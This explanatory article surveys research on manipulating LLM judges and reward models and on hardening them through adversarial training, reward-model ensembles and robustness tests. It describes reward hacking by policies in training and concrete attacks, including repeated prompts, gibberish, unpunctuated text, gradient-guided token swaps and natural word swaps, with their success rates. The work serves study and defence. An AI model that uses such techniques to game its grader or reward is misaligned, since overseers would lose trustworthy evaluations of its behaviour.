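# Do adversarial training and reasoning make AI judges and reward models harder to manipulate?

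## What are judge and reward models, and when is one robust?

Judge models and reward models are language models, or models built from them, that grade what other models write. A developer can have a judge compare a new chatbot with an old one on thousands of questions and publish the result as a benchmark score. The developer can also use the grades to train the chatbot, so that it learns to produce whatever earns high grades. In this kind of training, researchers call the chatbot the policy and its grade the reward.

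Cost is the main reason to leave grading to a model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies for up to 1,200 steps, so a full run required more than a million graded responses. Human annotators could not keep up with that volume at an affordable price. Models also grade tolerably well. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, report that agreement between model and human graders is often over 80%.

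Graders make mistakes, and some of those mistakes are easy to find and exploit. Developers mainly try to fix this by training the grader on responses that fooled it or by having it reason at length before it scores. Whether either method works depends a good deal on how hard the test is.

### Kinds of grader

A reward model is a language model modified to output a single number, which scores a response, instead of the next word. For example, given the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" and a paragraph about the scattering of sunlight, it might return 1.7. The score has no unit and is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses.

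A judge writes its verdict as text. Liu and colleagues had theirs give a whole number from 0 to 9. Other judges answer yes or no ("Is this reply polite?"), or read two responses side by side and pick A or B. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has short sample prompts for both scoring and choosing, which contain a line about helpfulness and accuracy, the question, the response, and the format of the verdict. Liu and colleagues got a finer reward by averaging the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probability. If a judge puts half its probability on 6 and half on 8, the reward is 7.

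A verifier is a judge that also sees a reference answer and decides whether the response matches it. If the question is "What is 15% of 80?" and the reference is 12, the verifier should accept "the answer is 12.0". Simple programs can miss many such matches. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Language models are more flexible, but they can also accept more wrong answers. On one set of competition problems in the same survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

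A reasoning judge is trained to write a chain of thought before its verdict. Suppose a response states that a train at 90 km/h covers 120 km in an hour and a half. The judge first calculates that 90 × 1.5 is 135, notes the mismatch, and then gives the response a 2. Any judge can be asked to explain itself, but developers have trained this one to use its reasoning to reach better verdicts.

### Who manipulates a grader?

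Sometimes people write text to get a high score. A company entering a leaderboard might do this, as might a student whose essay a model will mark. They can try thousands of variants and use text that no model would write on its own. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) studies a mild-looking version, in which an attacker adjusts the style of an answer to suit the judge.

A policy in training can exploit a verifier without intending to. One common training method samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose the policy writes eight wrong answers and the verifier mistakenly accepts one. That answer gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, which puts it roughly two and a half standard deviations above the average, so training makes similar text more probable. If the verifier accepts such text again in the next batch, training reinforces it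 further. This is called reward hacking, where the policy's reward rises while its work gets no better.

The distinction matters because a determined attacker can find texts that a policy in training would almost never produce, so a grader that such an attacker easily fools might still be usable in training. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) compares attack strings by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a piece of text. Strings from one well-known family of automated attacks have perplexities in the millions and up, so a policy is very unlikely to produce them by chance. The strings that Li and colleagues found by sampling likely text have perplexities between 1 and about 100.

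A grader's overall error rate is a rather poor predictor of how robust it will be in training, because a policy can exploit only some errors. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the response. In one experiment they cite, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and the policy's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. In another, researchers planted a fault that rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with clean rewards. Some natural faults are just as simple, such as verifiers that accept an empty answer.

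### How a reward model learns, and how a policy learns from it

Developers train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. An annotator, human or machine, marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Training then lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

R is the score the model gives a response, and log is the natural logarithm. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's probability that an annotator would prefer the chosen response. The loss is small when the model gave the annotator's choice a high probability.

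Suppose a reward model gives a good response 1.0 and a bad one 3.0. The difference is −2, the model's probability for the right choice is about 0.12, and the loss is about 2.13. The developer adds the pair to the training data, with the good response marked as chosen. After retraining, the good response scores 1.5 and the bad one −0.5. The difference is +2, the probability is about 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13.

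The loss pushes on the model's scores with a strength of one minus that probability, which was 0.88 before training and is 0.12 after. A reward model therefore learns little from pairs it already ranks correctly and much more from pairs it gets badly wrong, which is why it is useful to collect responses that fool it. The loss also covers only the pairs in the training data, so a reward model's score for an unfamiliar kind of response is a side effect of training on familiar ones.

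The policy then learns from the finished reward model. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give the usual objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

E[ R_θ(x, y) − β · D_KL( π_φ(·|x) ‖ π_SFT(·|x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt and y is the policy's response to it. R_θ is the reward model, whose parameters θ stay fixed at this stage. The policy π_φ assigns a probability to every possible response to x, and training adjusts its parameters φ. π_SFT is the policy before this training, usually after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. E is the average over prompts and the responses the policy generates. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π_φ has moved from π_SFT. It is the average, over responses generated by π_φ, of the logarithm of each response's probability under π_φ divided by its probability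 under π_SFT. The constant β sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

In the example before the fix, the bad response scores 2 points higher than the good one. With the penalty, the odds of the bad response against the good one therefore grow by a factor of e^(2/β) at the optimum. That factor is about 7 when β = 1 and nearly half a billion when β = 0.1. The penalty slows the drift toward high scores equally, whether or not the scores are deserved.

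### Adversarial training, and a standing worry about it

The general recipe for adversarial training comes from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and L is the model's loss. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, such as shifting every pixel by a tiny amount. The inner step searches for the change that raises the loss most, and the outer step trains the model on the changed image with its correct label. For a grader, the inner step searches for a response that gets a much better grade than it deserves, and the outer step trains the grader on that response with the grade it should have had. This produces a hardened judge or reward model.

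If the loss stays low for every change in S, no allowed attack succeeds. This guarantee holds only for changes in S, and only if the search found the worst case. Both conditions are hard to meet for text. There is no natural definition of a "small change" to an essay, and a policy isn't restricted to small changes anyway. Adversarial training may therefore fix only the inputs that someone found.

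Training an image classifier against one kind of attack can also protect it against others, but too much of that training weakens the wider protection. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers against one main attack and tested them on that attack and six others, such as simulated fog and snow. On their scale, 100 is roughly the robustness of a model trained on the attack in question. Models with ordinary training scored 7 on the main attack and 14 on the unforeseen ones. Moderate adversarial training raised these scores to 72 and 42. Much stronger training raised the first to 88 but lowered the second to 32. These results are a reason to check whether graders have the same weakness, but they don't show that graders do, because the experiments used images rather than text.

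### Four tests of increasing severity

Most experiments report one of two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a manipulated response gets the grade the attacker wanted. A verifier's false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts as correct.

Attack success rates and false positive rates from different papers are rarely directly comparable because papers count them differently. Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as a success when the reward model ranks one response higher and a trusted grader ranks the other higher. For some experiments they use a stricter rule: the response must score above average on the attacked model and at least 1.96 standard deviations below average on the trusted one. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) count an attack that edits a bad response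 as a success if the edited response outscores the good one, but count an attack that inserts sentences into a good response as a success if the score rises by any amount. False positive rates depend on whether they are calculated for each string or for the whole set. If ten strings each fool a verifier on a different tenth of the questions, the rate is 10% per string, but 100% if a question counts whenever any of the strings works.

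The least demanding test uses a fixed set of attacks collected before the defense existed. It takes little effort to run, and anyone can repeat it. But a good result may show little more than memorization if the training data contained very similar attacks.

A harder test uses a kind of attack that the model wasn't trained on. For example, a developer might train a reward model on responses with swapped words and then test it on responses with an irrelevant sentence inserted. This directly tests how the model handles unforeseen inputs, and Tamber and colleagues find that the protection from the usual training methods often doesn't carry over to new kinds of attack. However, the attacker in this test hasn't examined the hardened model.

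In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defense and runs a new search against the hardened judge with a large search budget. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most of the other language-model defenses they examined had looked nearly perfect against older attacks but failed against adaptive ones. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of editing, with 256 candidates in each, and found that smaller budgets could make a model look more robust than it was.

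The last test is to train a policy against the judge. Bukharin and colleagues call the time until reward hacking sets in the only known reliable measure of a reward model's robustness. This tests the judge throughout a training run, on responses that change as the policy does, although a policy will never try the gibberish that an adaptive attack might. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. They suspect that fixed audits understate the danger in training, though nobody has measured that directly.

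This test requires detecting when the policy has stopped improving, and human ratings at every step would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a workaround that most later experiments copy. They treated one large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the ground truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the same responses.

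The small model's score kept climbing, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For the simplest method, which samples many responses and keeps the one that the small model scores highest, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted constants. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started by d = a/b. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their peak came later. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score that a policy could reach at a given distance from the starting policy, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

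More preference data also helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, provided the policy could move far enough to use them. Constants aside, doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. The paper's theory assumes that pairs are picked without any knowledge of the rewards, but adversarial training picks pairs because the reward model got them wrong, so it might gain more from the same number of comparisons.

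A gold judge is still a stand-in for what people actually want. Gao and colleagues pointed out that their setup misses any gap between the two, and they thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a grader. But some of the newer policies that Liu and colleagues trained against reasoning judges earned high marks from the gold judge by fooling it too.

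## How does training on machine-found failures change a reward model?

Researchers have found some faults in reward models by hand, such as high scores for needlessly long answers. Searching by hand is slow and finds only the faults someone thought to look for. In April 2025, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech automated the search with a method called Adv-RM. They train a language model to write bad responses that a reward model scores highly, add those responses to the reward model's training data as examples to score low, and retrain it. Policies trained against the new reward model keep improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual.

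### Using disagreement to find bad responses

An automated search has to distinguish bad responses with high scores from good ones, and people can't check every candidate. Adv-RM does this by comparing the scores of the reward model under attack (the target) with those of a second reward model (the comparison model). If the target gives a response a high score and the comparison model gives it a very low one, at least one of them has made a large error.

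Such disagreements are common, even between models with nearly the same accuracy. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, which determine a model's initial parameters and the data it sees. The largest models for one summarization task averaged 71.4% accuracy on familiar data, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. The models' rankings diverged further as a policy was trained against one of them. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports similar disagreement among ten reward models trained the same way.

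Disagreement is useful here only if it indicates low quality. To check whether it does, Bukharin and colleagues compared it with the scores of a gold reward model. The two were almost uncorrelated for ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 for responses from Adv-RM's attacker, where disagreement was much larger.

The attacker starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chatbot from Meta, and learns by reinforcement learning. It writes whole responses of its own, whereas many older attacks change a few words in an existing text. Its reward for a response is

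R₁ − λR₂, provided that R₁ > T

R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the comparison model's, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. T is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt. A response that misses this threshold always gets a lower reward than one that passes it. The constant λ sets the weight of the comparison model's score, and the team tried values of 8, 10 and 12.

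Suppose λ is 10 and the target scores a response at 1.0, which is above the threshold. If the comparison model scores it at −2.0, the attacker's reward is 1.0 − 10 × (−2.0) = 21. If the comparison model scores it at 0.9, the reward is 1.0 − 10 × 0.9 = −8. Training therefore moves the attacker toward responses that the comparison model scores very low.

The large weight matters because two models can also disagree about a good response. With λ = 1, a response with scores of 5.0 and 2.0 would earn 3, even though both models rate it well above average. A response with scores of 1.0 and −2.0 would earn the same. With λ = 10, the first response earns −15. The threshold excludes responses that the target already scores low, since these need no fixing. Without it, a response with scores of −2.0 and −3.0 would earn 28.

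The attack mostly stopped working when Bukharin and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. The full method succeeded on 93% of prompts under their strict rule, which requires an above-average score from the target and a very low one from the gold model. It succeeded on 16% with equal weights and on none without the threshold.

### From failures to training data

The attacker produces many responses during training, and a filter keeps only the most extreme. To pass, a response must score above the threshold on the target, and its R₁ − λR₂ must be at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. If the values for ordinary responses were normally distributed, only about 2.5% of them would be that high. Without the filter, the success rate falls from 93% to 73%.

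Each remaining response becomes the rejected half of a training pair. The chosen half is an ordinary response to the same prompt, which must have an above-average score from the target. No person checks these labels, which rest on the assumption that a response with such extreme disagreement is worse than a decent ordinary one. When human annotators judged similar pairs from attacks on three leading reward models, they agreed with this ranking in 79% to 100% of cases, so a minority of the labels may be wrong or debatable.

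The team adds about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and trains a new reward model from scratch. They then attack the new model, collect its failures, add those as well, and train again. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, so they stopped. (In some later schemes, such as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, the grader and its attacker train against each other.)

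In the synthetic tests, policies did best when the reward model had trained on around 1,000 adversarial examples, and less well when it had trained on many more. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits because the examples are too alike. This is plausible because reinforcement learning tends to repeat whatever already works, and an attacker that finds one reliable trick will probably keep using it.

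### Attacks on leading reward models

The first test was synthetic, in the style of Gao and colleagues. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard and labeled the training data for two 8-billion-parameter models, the target and the comparison model. The attacker wrote four responses to each of 128 test prompts, and the researchers kept the response with the most disagreement for each prompt. All the kept responses succeeded, even under the strict rule.

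Other methods succeeded far less often. TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, succeeded on 19% of test prompts under the looser rule and on none under the strict one. Ordinary reward hacking, tested by training a policy against the target for three times as long as was useful, succeeded on 8% of prompts, or 1% under the strict rule. Most of that policy's responses were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Relying on ordinary reward hacking would therefore be a slow way to collect failures.

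The next targets were three of the best reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt. The two often differ in something subtle but checkable, such as a bug or a false statement. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better response higher.

Four human annotators compared the attacker's responses with ordinary ones, rating 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced each response. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged pairs for 128 prompts. The table shows how often each grader agreed that an attack had worked, meaning that the target had scored the worse response higher.

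| Reward model attacked | Humans | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | What it wrongly rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | Text without punctuation |

These faults are crude for models that do well at spotting subtle bugs. The benchmark doesn't reveal them because its wrong answers are ones a person or a chatbot might plausibly write, and such answers rarely just repeat the question.

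Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another. Bukharin and colleagues found some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models, although NVIDIA made both. This result partly follows from the method. Llama-Nemotron 70B was the comparison model for the attacks on the other two, so their attackers had learned to write text that it scored low, which made shared faults hard to find. The result is therefore limited evidence that each reward model has its own faults and needs its own search.

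The graders' verdicts on Llama-Nemotron 70B suggest that automated checks can overstate a reward model's robustness. Llama 405B's verdicts implied that the reward model resisted three quarters of the attacks, while humans thought that five in six had succeeded. The scoring rule may explain part of the gap. The researchers showed each pair to the language models in both orders and counted an attack as successful only if the verdict was the same both times, so an inconsistent judge makes a reward model look more robust. They also point out that the adversarial text may have fooled the judge itself.

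Automated judges can overcount successful attacks as well as undercount them. In TextFooler's attacks on the Skywork model, humans counted 20% of the attempts as successes, DeepSeek-R1 counted 56% and Llama 405B counted 2%. A developer therefore can't correct for a judge's errors by adding a fixed amount to its count. Even a few dozen human ratings for each new kind of attack would reveal gaps this large.

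### What happens to the policy

The main purpose of retraining is to get a better policy. In the synthetic test, Bukharin and colleagues found that policies trained against the hardened reward model reached a slightly higher gold score than usual and then largely kept it, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the later decline. This is useful because developers usually can't see when a policy's true quality peaks. If quality falls slowly after the peak, stopping a bit late does little harm.

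The results were similar with human preference data, where policies trained with Adv-RM stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary reward model. The runs were fairly short, and with the ordinary reward model the policy peaked after about 80 steps. RRM, which adds randomly chosen responses to the training data, came closest to Adv-RM, but training with Adv-RM was more stable. Tamber and colleagues also report less reward hacking with reward models that were adversarially trained in a different way.

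However, no humans rated these policies. DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and the Llama-Nemotron 70B reward model graded their responses to 128 prompts. Llama 405B had missed most of the successful attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, which had given high scores to gibberish. Some reward hacking may therefore have gone unnoticed, though it's reassuring that three quite different graders showed the same general pattern.

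Accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed, with the RewardBench score rising from 83.3 to 84.0. The largest gain was on difficult chat questions, from 61.2 to 64.0, while the score on easier chat questions fell from 97.2 to 96.1. This isn't an independent test, because the team had used RewardBench to decide which version of each reward model to keep. Still, the results suggest that making the model more robust didn't greatly reduce its accuracy.

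Two rounds of Adv-RM triple the computing time needed for training. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model normally takes 32 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's A100 chips, and training a policy against it takes another 192, for a total of 224. Each round of Adv-RM adds 192 GPU-hours to train an attacker and 32 to train a new reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672.

### Combining several reward models instead

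A developer with several reward models could also score the policy's responses with all of them. If one model mistakenly gives a response a high score, the other models' scores may correct the error. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were among the first to propose these ensembles as a defense against reward hacking in language models.

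The scores can be combined in more or less cautious ways. Suppose two models give a response 1.0 and −2.0. The mean is −0.5, and the minimum, which is the most cautious choice, is −2.0. Another common rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

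−c · log( average of e^(−r/c) )

Here r is each model's score, and the constant c sets the degree of caution. A very large c gives the mean, and a c close to zero gives the minimum. With c = 1, the combined score in the example is about −1.36.

Ensembles of reward models help, especially when their members are pretrained separately. Eisenstein and colleagues had reward models pick the best of many candidate summaries and measured how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above an ordinary one. The rate was 85.3% on average for single models, 87.3% for an ensemble of five that shared the same pretraining, and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. Separate pretraining takes a lot of compute because each member needs its own run.

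The benefit depends on how strongly the members' errors correlate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a standard formula for the number of fully independent judges that an ensemble is worth:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

J is the number of judges, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two.

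In tests by Bukharin and colleagues, Adv-RM matched or outperformed ensembles on synthetic data and was more stable on real preferences. The correlation of −0.05 may explain why disagreement penalties did no better. Most responses in training are ordinary, and for these a disagreement penalty is mostly noise. Adv-RM uses disagreement only where it is extreme. It also needs only one reward model during policy training, while an ensemble must score every response several times.

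Ensembles fail when all their members make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat policy against an ensemble and found that the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training against another ensemble doubled the length of summaries. Training against a third, meant to reward factual accuracy, led to short summaries that left out numbers. In each case, every member of the ensemble had rewarded the change. Reward models tend to score borderline cases differently, but far from their training data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

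Adding more reward models to an ensemble doesn't remove a bias they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as an ensemble of n reward models grows, the performance of the resulting policy approaches what the average of all such models would produce, with the gap shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. A large ensemble is therefore almost as good as a perfect reward model if the models' errors average out to zero, but the policy learns any bias the models share.

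### What remains after two rounds

Adv-RM also misses faults that the target and comparison models share. Suppose both give a terrible response 2.0. With λ = 10, the attacker's reward is 2.0 − 20 = −18, so it learns to avoid such responses. The fault never enters the training data, however many rounds the developer runs. Bukharin and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

The choice of comparison model therefore matters a lot. In the synthetic test, the comparison model differed from the target only in the order of its training data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining tend to overrate each other's top-scoring responses, so this pair probably misses more faults than two separately pretrained models would.

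Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores of a group of judges can't, alone, reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives a response 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 that every judge overrated by 3. The scores and the amount of disagreement are identical in both cases, so the developer needs an outside measure of quality. A single stronger judge isn't enough, because noise in its scores looks exactly like an error shared by all the others. Two outside measures with unrelated errors would work, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

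The attack's failure after two rounds is therefore only limited evidence that the reward model is robust. In each round the researchers trained a new attacker against the latest reward model, which is a harder test than replaying old attacks. But they used the same attack method each time, and the reward model had been trained on that method's output. If the attacker finds no failures, the reward model may have few faults left, or it may have faults that this attacker can't find. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, later fooled newer top-ranked reward models with a search that needs no comparison model and isn't limited to readable text, though they didn't test it on a model trained with Adv-RM.

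*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) builds training data without a comparison model. The method first trains a policy on preference data with the labels reversed, so that the policy writes bad responses. At each step, it takes the policy's most likely next words and picks one that the reward model scores highly, with some weight on fluency. The result should be a bad response with a high score. The method also steers a well-behaved policy toward good responses with low scores, which Adv-RM doesn't look for. It then adds both kinds of failure to the training data and retrains the reward model.

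On one dataset, machine-found failures added about 4,250 pairs to the original 42,537. Averaged across padding, repetition, misspellings and capital letters, the new reward model was less sensitive to these changes, although it did slightly worse on capital letters. Accuracy on unaltered responses fell from 63.3% to 62.7%, and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second dataset. With 512 test examples from each dataset, differences this small could be due to chance.

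This approach can in principle find faults that every reward model shares, because its labels come from the policy that wrote the response rather than from another reward model's score. The labels are correct only if the policy's responses stay reliably bad, or reliably good, while the search pushes the policy toward unusual text. Pathmanathan and Huang checked this with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4. They don't claim their reward model is robust to every way of rewording a response, since no search could generate them all.

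## Does training against one kind of attack protect against others?

A developer can't collect examples of every attack, so adversarial training is much more useful if it also protects against attacks outside the training data. In February 2026, Tamber and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this on reward models. They trained models in six ways and attacked each one in four ways. Training on scrambled letters gave some protection against scrambled tokens (the words and word pieces that a language model reads), and vice versa. But no training method did much to stop an attacker who replaces words with other plausible words.

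### Early signs of wider protection

Results from two earlier methods had suggested that narrow training could have broad benefits. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, noted that reward models learn preferences unrelated to the prompt. In their training data, around 60% of the chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones, so a model could beat chance by always picking the longer response.

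RRM fixes this by pairing responses with the wrong prompts. For example, it might take a long, well-formatted answer about taxes and add it as the rejected response to a cooking question, with an ordinary answer about cooking as the chosen one. It also adds pairs of off-topic answers and labels them as ties. This makes length and formatting much less useful for telling chosen responses from rejected ones.

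RRM raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. When the reward model picked the best of 64 responses, the average length of its picks fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770. The team also created an artificial bias by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data. RRM picked responses with this phrase less often than an ordinary reward model did. RRM can therefore weaken a bias that nobody has identified in advance. But it only reuses existing responses, so it provides no examples of text unlike anything in the data, such as gibberish.

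*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 small text transformations to RewardBench questions, including typos, extra quotation marks and irrelevant sentences. Most of these affect both responses equally, so the better response should still score higher. Leading reward models often failed this test, and some did worse than chance. On mathematics problems, swapping the final-answer formats of the right and wrong responses could reduce accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

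Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and a paraphrase of it. Their loss, averaged over the training data, is

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

Here s is the response y's score in the training data, ỹ is the paraphrase, and α, which was set to 10, is the weight of the second term. On difficult chat questions, the transformations other than paraphrasing reduced a standard model's accuracy by 17.1 points, but the new model's by only 8.9.

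About half of this improvement comes from lower accuracy on the unaltered questions. Accuracy on the unaltered difficult chat questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, while accuracy on the altered ones rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. On safety questions, accuracy fell on both. So paraphrase training carried over to other changes, but less than the smaller gap between unaltered and altered questions suggests.

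RRM also helps with these transformations. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the benchmark and measured average accuracies of 60.0% for a standard reward model, 64.7% for RRM and 67.9% for their own method. Their method adds training responses that a language model has made better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, along with off-topic ties like RRM's. It does not train on any of the benchmark's transformations.

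However, all these tests use a fixed list of changes, and Wu and colleagues expected attacks aimed at a particular model to do more damage. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) makes a similar point about process reward models, which score the steps of a solution.

### Six ways to train

Tamber and colleagues used attacks that search for the model's weaknesses. Their main reward model had 3 billion parameters and started as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For comparison, they ran the same experiments on retrievers and rerankers, two kinds of search-engine model that score how relevant a passage is to a query. Retrievers search a whole collection, and rerankers sort the top results.

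Three of the training methods add a hinge penalty to the usual loss:

w · max(0, R(x, y′) − R(x, y))²

Here y is an ordinary response, y′ is a damaged copy, and w is a weight. If the original scores 1.0 and the copy scores 0.7, the penalty is zero. If the copy instead scores 1.6, the penalty is 0.36w, and training pushes the two scores back toward the right order. Unlike Adv-RM, this method needs no second reward model to label the examples, because random damage rarely improves a response.

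In simple-edit training, a program makes the damaged copy with a single random change. It inserts, deletes or swaps characters, or it duplicates, deletes or swaps words. For example, "The sky is blue" might become "The syk is blue". These edits take little compute because the program doesn't need to run the model.

Gradient-guided training replaces tokens with ones that should raise the score. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as these numbers change. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between two tokens' embeddings gives a quick estimate of how much swapping one token for the other would raise the score. This method, called HotFlip, needs access to the model's parameters, and the swaps it finds often make no sense.

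In insertion training, the damaged copy contains an unrelated sentence. For example, an answer about tax law might include a sentence about a football club, which shouldn't raise its score. The inserted sentences come from Wikipedia and a large collection of web passages, with separate sets for training and testing.

Embedding training changes the tokens' embeddings and leaves the text as it is, using projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard way to carry out the inner step of Mądry and colleagues' recipe. This training shifts every token's embedding by a small random amount, then takes one step in the direction that raises the loss most. If the result is farther than ε from the original, the procedure moves it back to that distance. The model trains on both the original and shifted embeddings. A shifted embedding usually matches no real token, so this method covers small changes in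 every direction but not the large jump from one word to another.

Paraphrase training follows the same idea as Wu and colleagues' method. A language model rewords each response, and training penalizes the squared difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. The penalty is the same whether the paraphrase scores too high or too low.

The combination uses everything except paraphrases. It applies embedding shifts to all the text and alters each response with a simple edit, a gradient-guided swap or an inserted sentence, chosen at random. Training the 3-billion-parameter model this way took about nine hours on four H100 GPUs.

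The team tried each single method at three strengths. The medium strength gave the lowest ordinary loss on held-out preference data, so it favors accuracy over robustness.

### What carries over

The test used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, each with one good and three bad responses. Tamber and colleagues kept only prompts whose responses every model had ranked correctly before the attack. Three of the attacks then edited the bad responses to make them outscore the good one. At each step, a beam search tried 16 edits on each of 16 versions of a response and kept the best 16 results for the next step. If none outscored the good response, the search stopped after 512 steps, or about 131,000 edited versions.

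Two of the editing attacks use the simple edits and gradient-guided swaps described above. The third makes natural word swaps, using words that a second language model suggests to fit the context. The fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the good response and succeeds if the score rises at all. It involves no search, so its success rates aren't comparable with those of the others.

The table gives success rates against the reward model at medium training strength. The average number of edits is in parentheses, with each failed attack counted as 512 edits.

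| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Natural word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Embedding shifts (PGD) | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
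| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combination | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Protection carries over best from gradient-guided swaps to simple edits. Training on the swaps reduced the success rate of simple edits from 93.3% to 73.7%, compared with 67.0% after training on simple edits themselves. Both attacks produce broken text, so a model that learns not to reward one kind probably becomes less likely to reward the other.

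Natural word swaps are the best test of whether the combination protects against unfamiliar attacks, because its training data contained versions of the other three attacks but not this one. They still succeeded 97.0% of the time. They needed fewer edits than gradient-guided attacks and don't require access to the model's parameters. They also tend to leave the text fairly readable, so a filter for gibberish would miss many of them.

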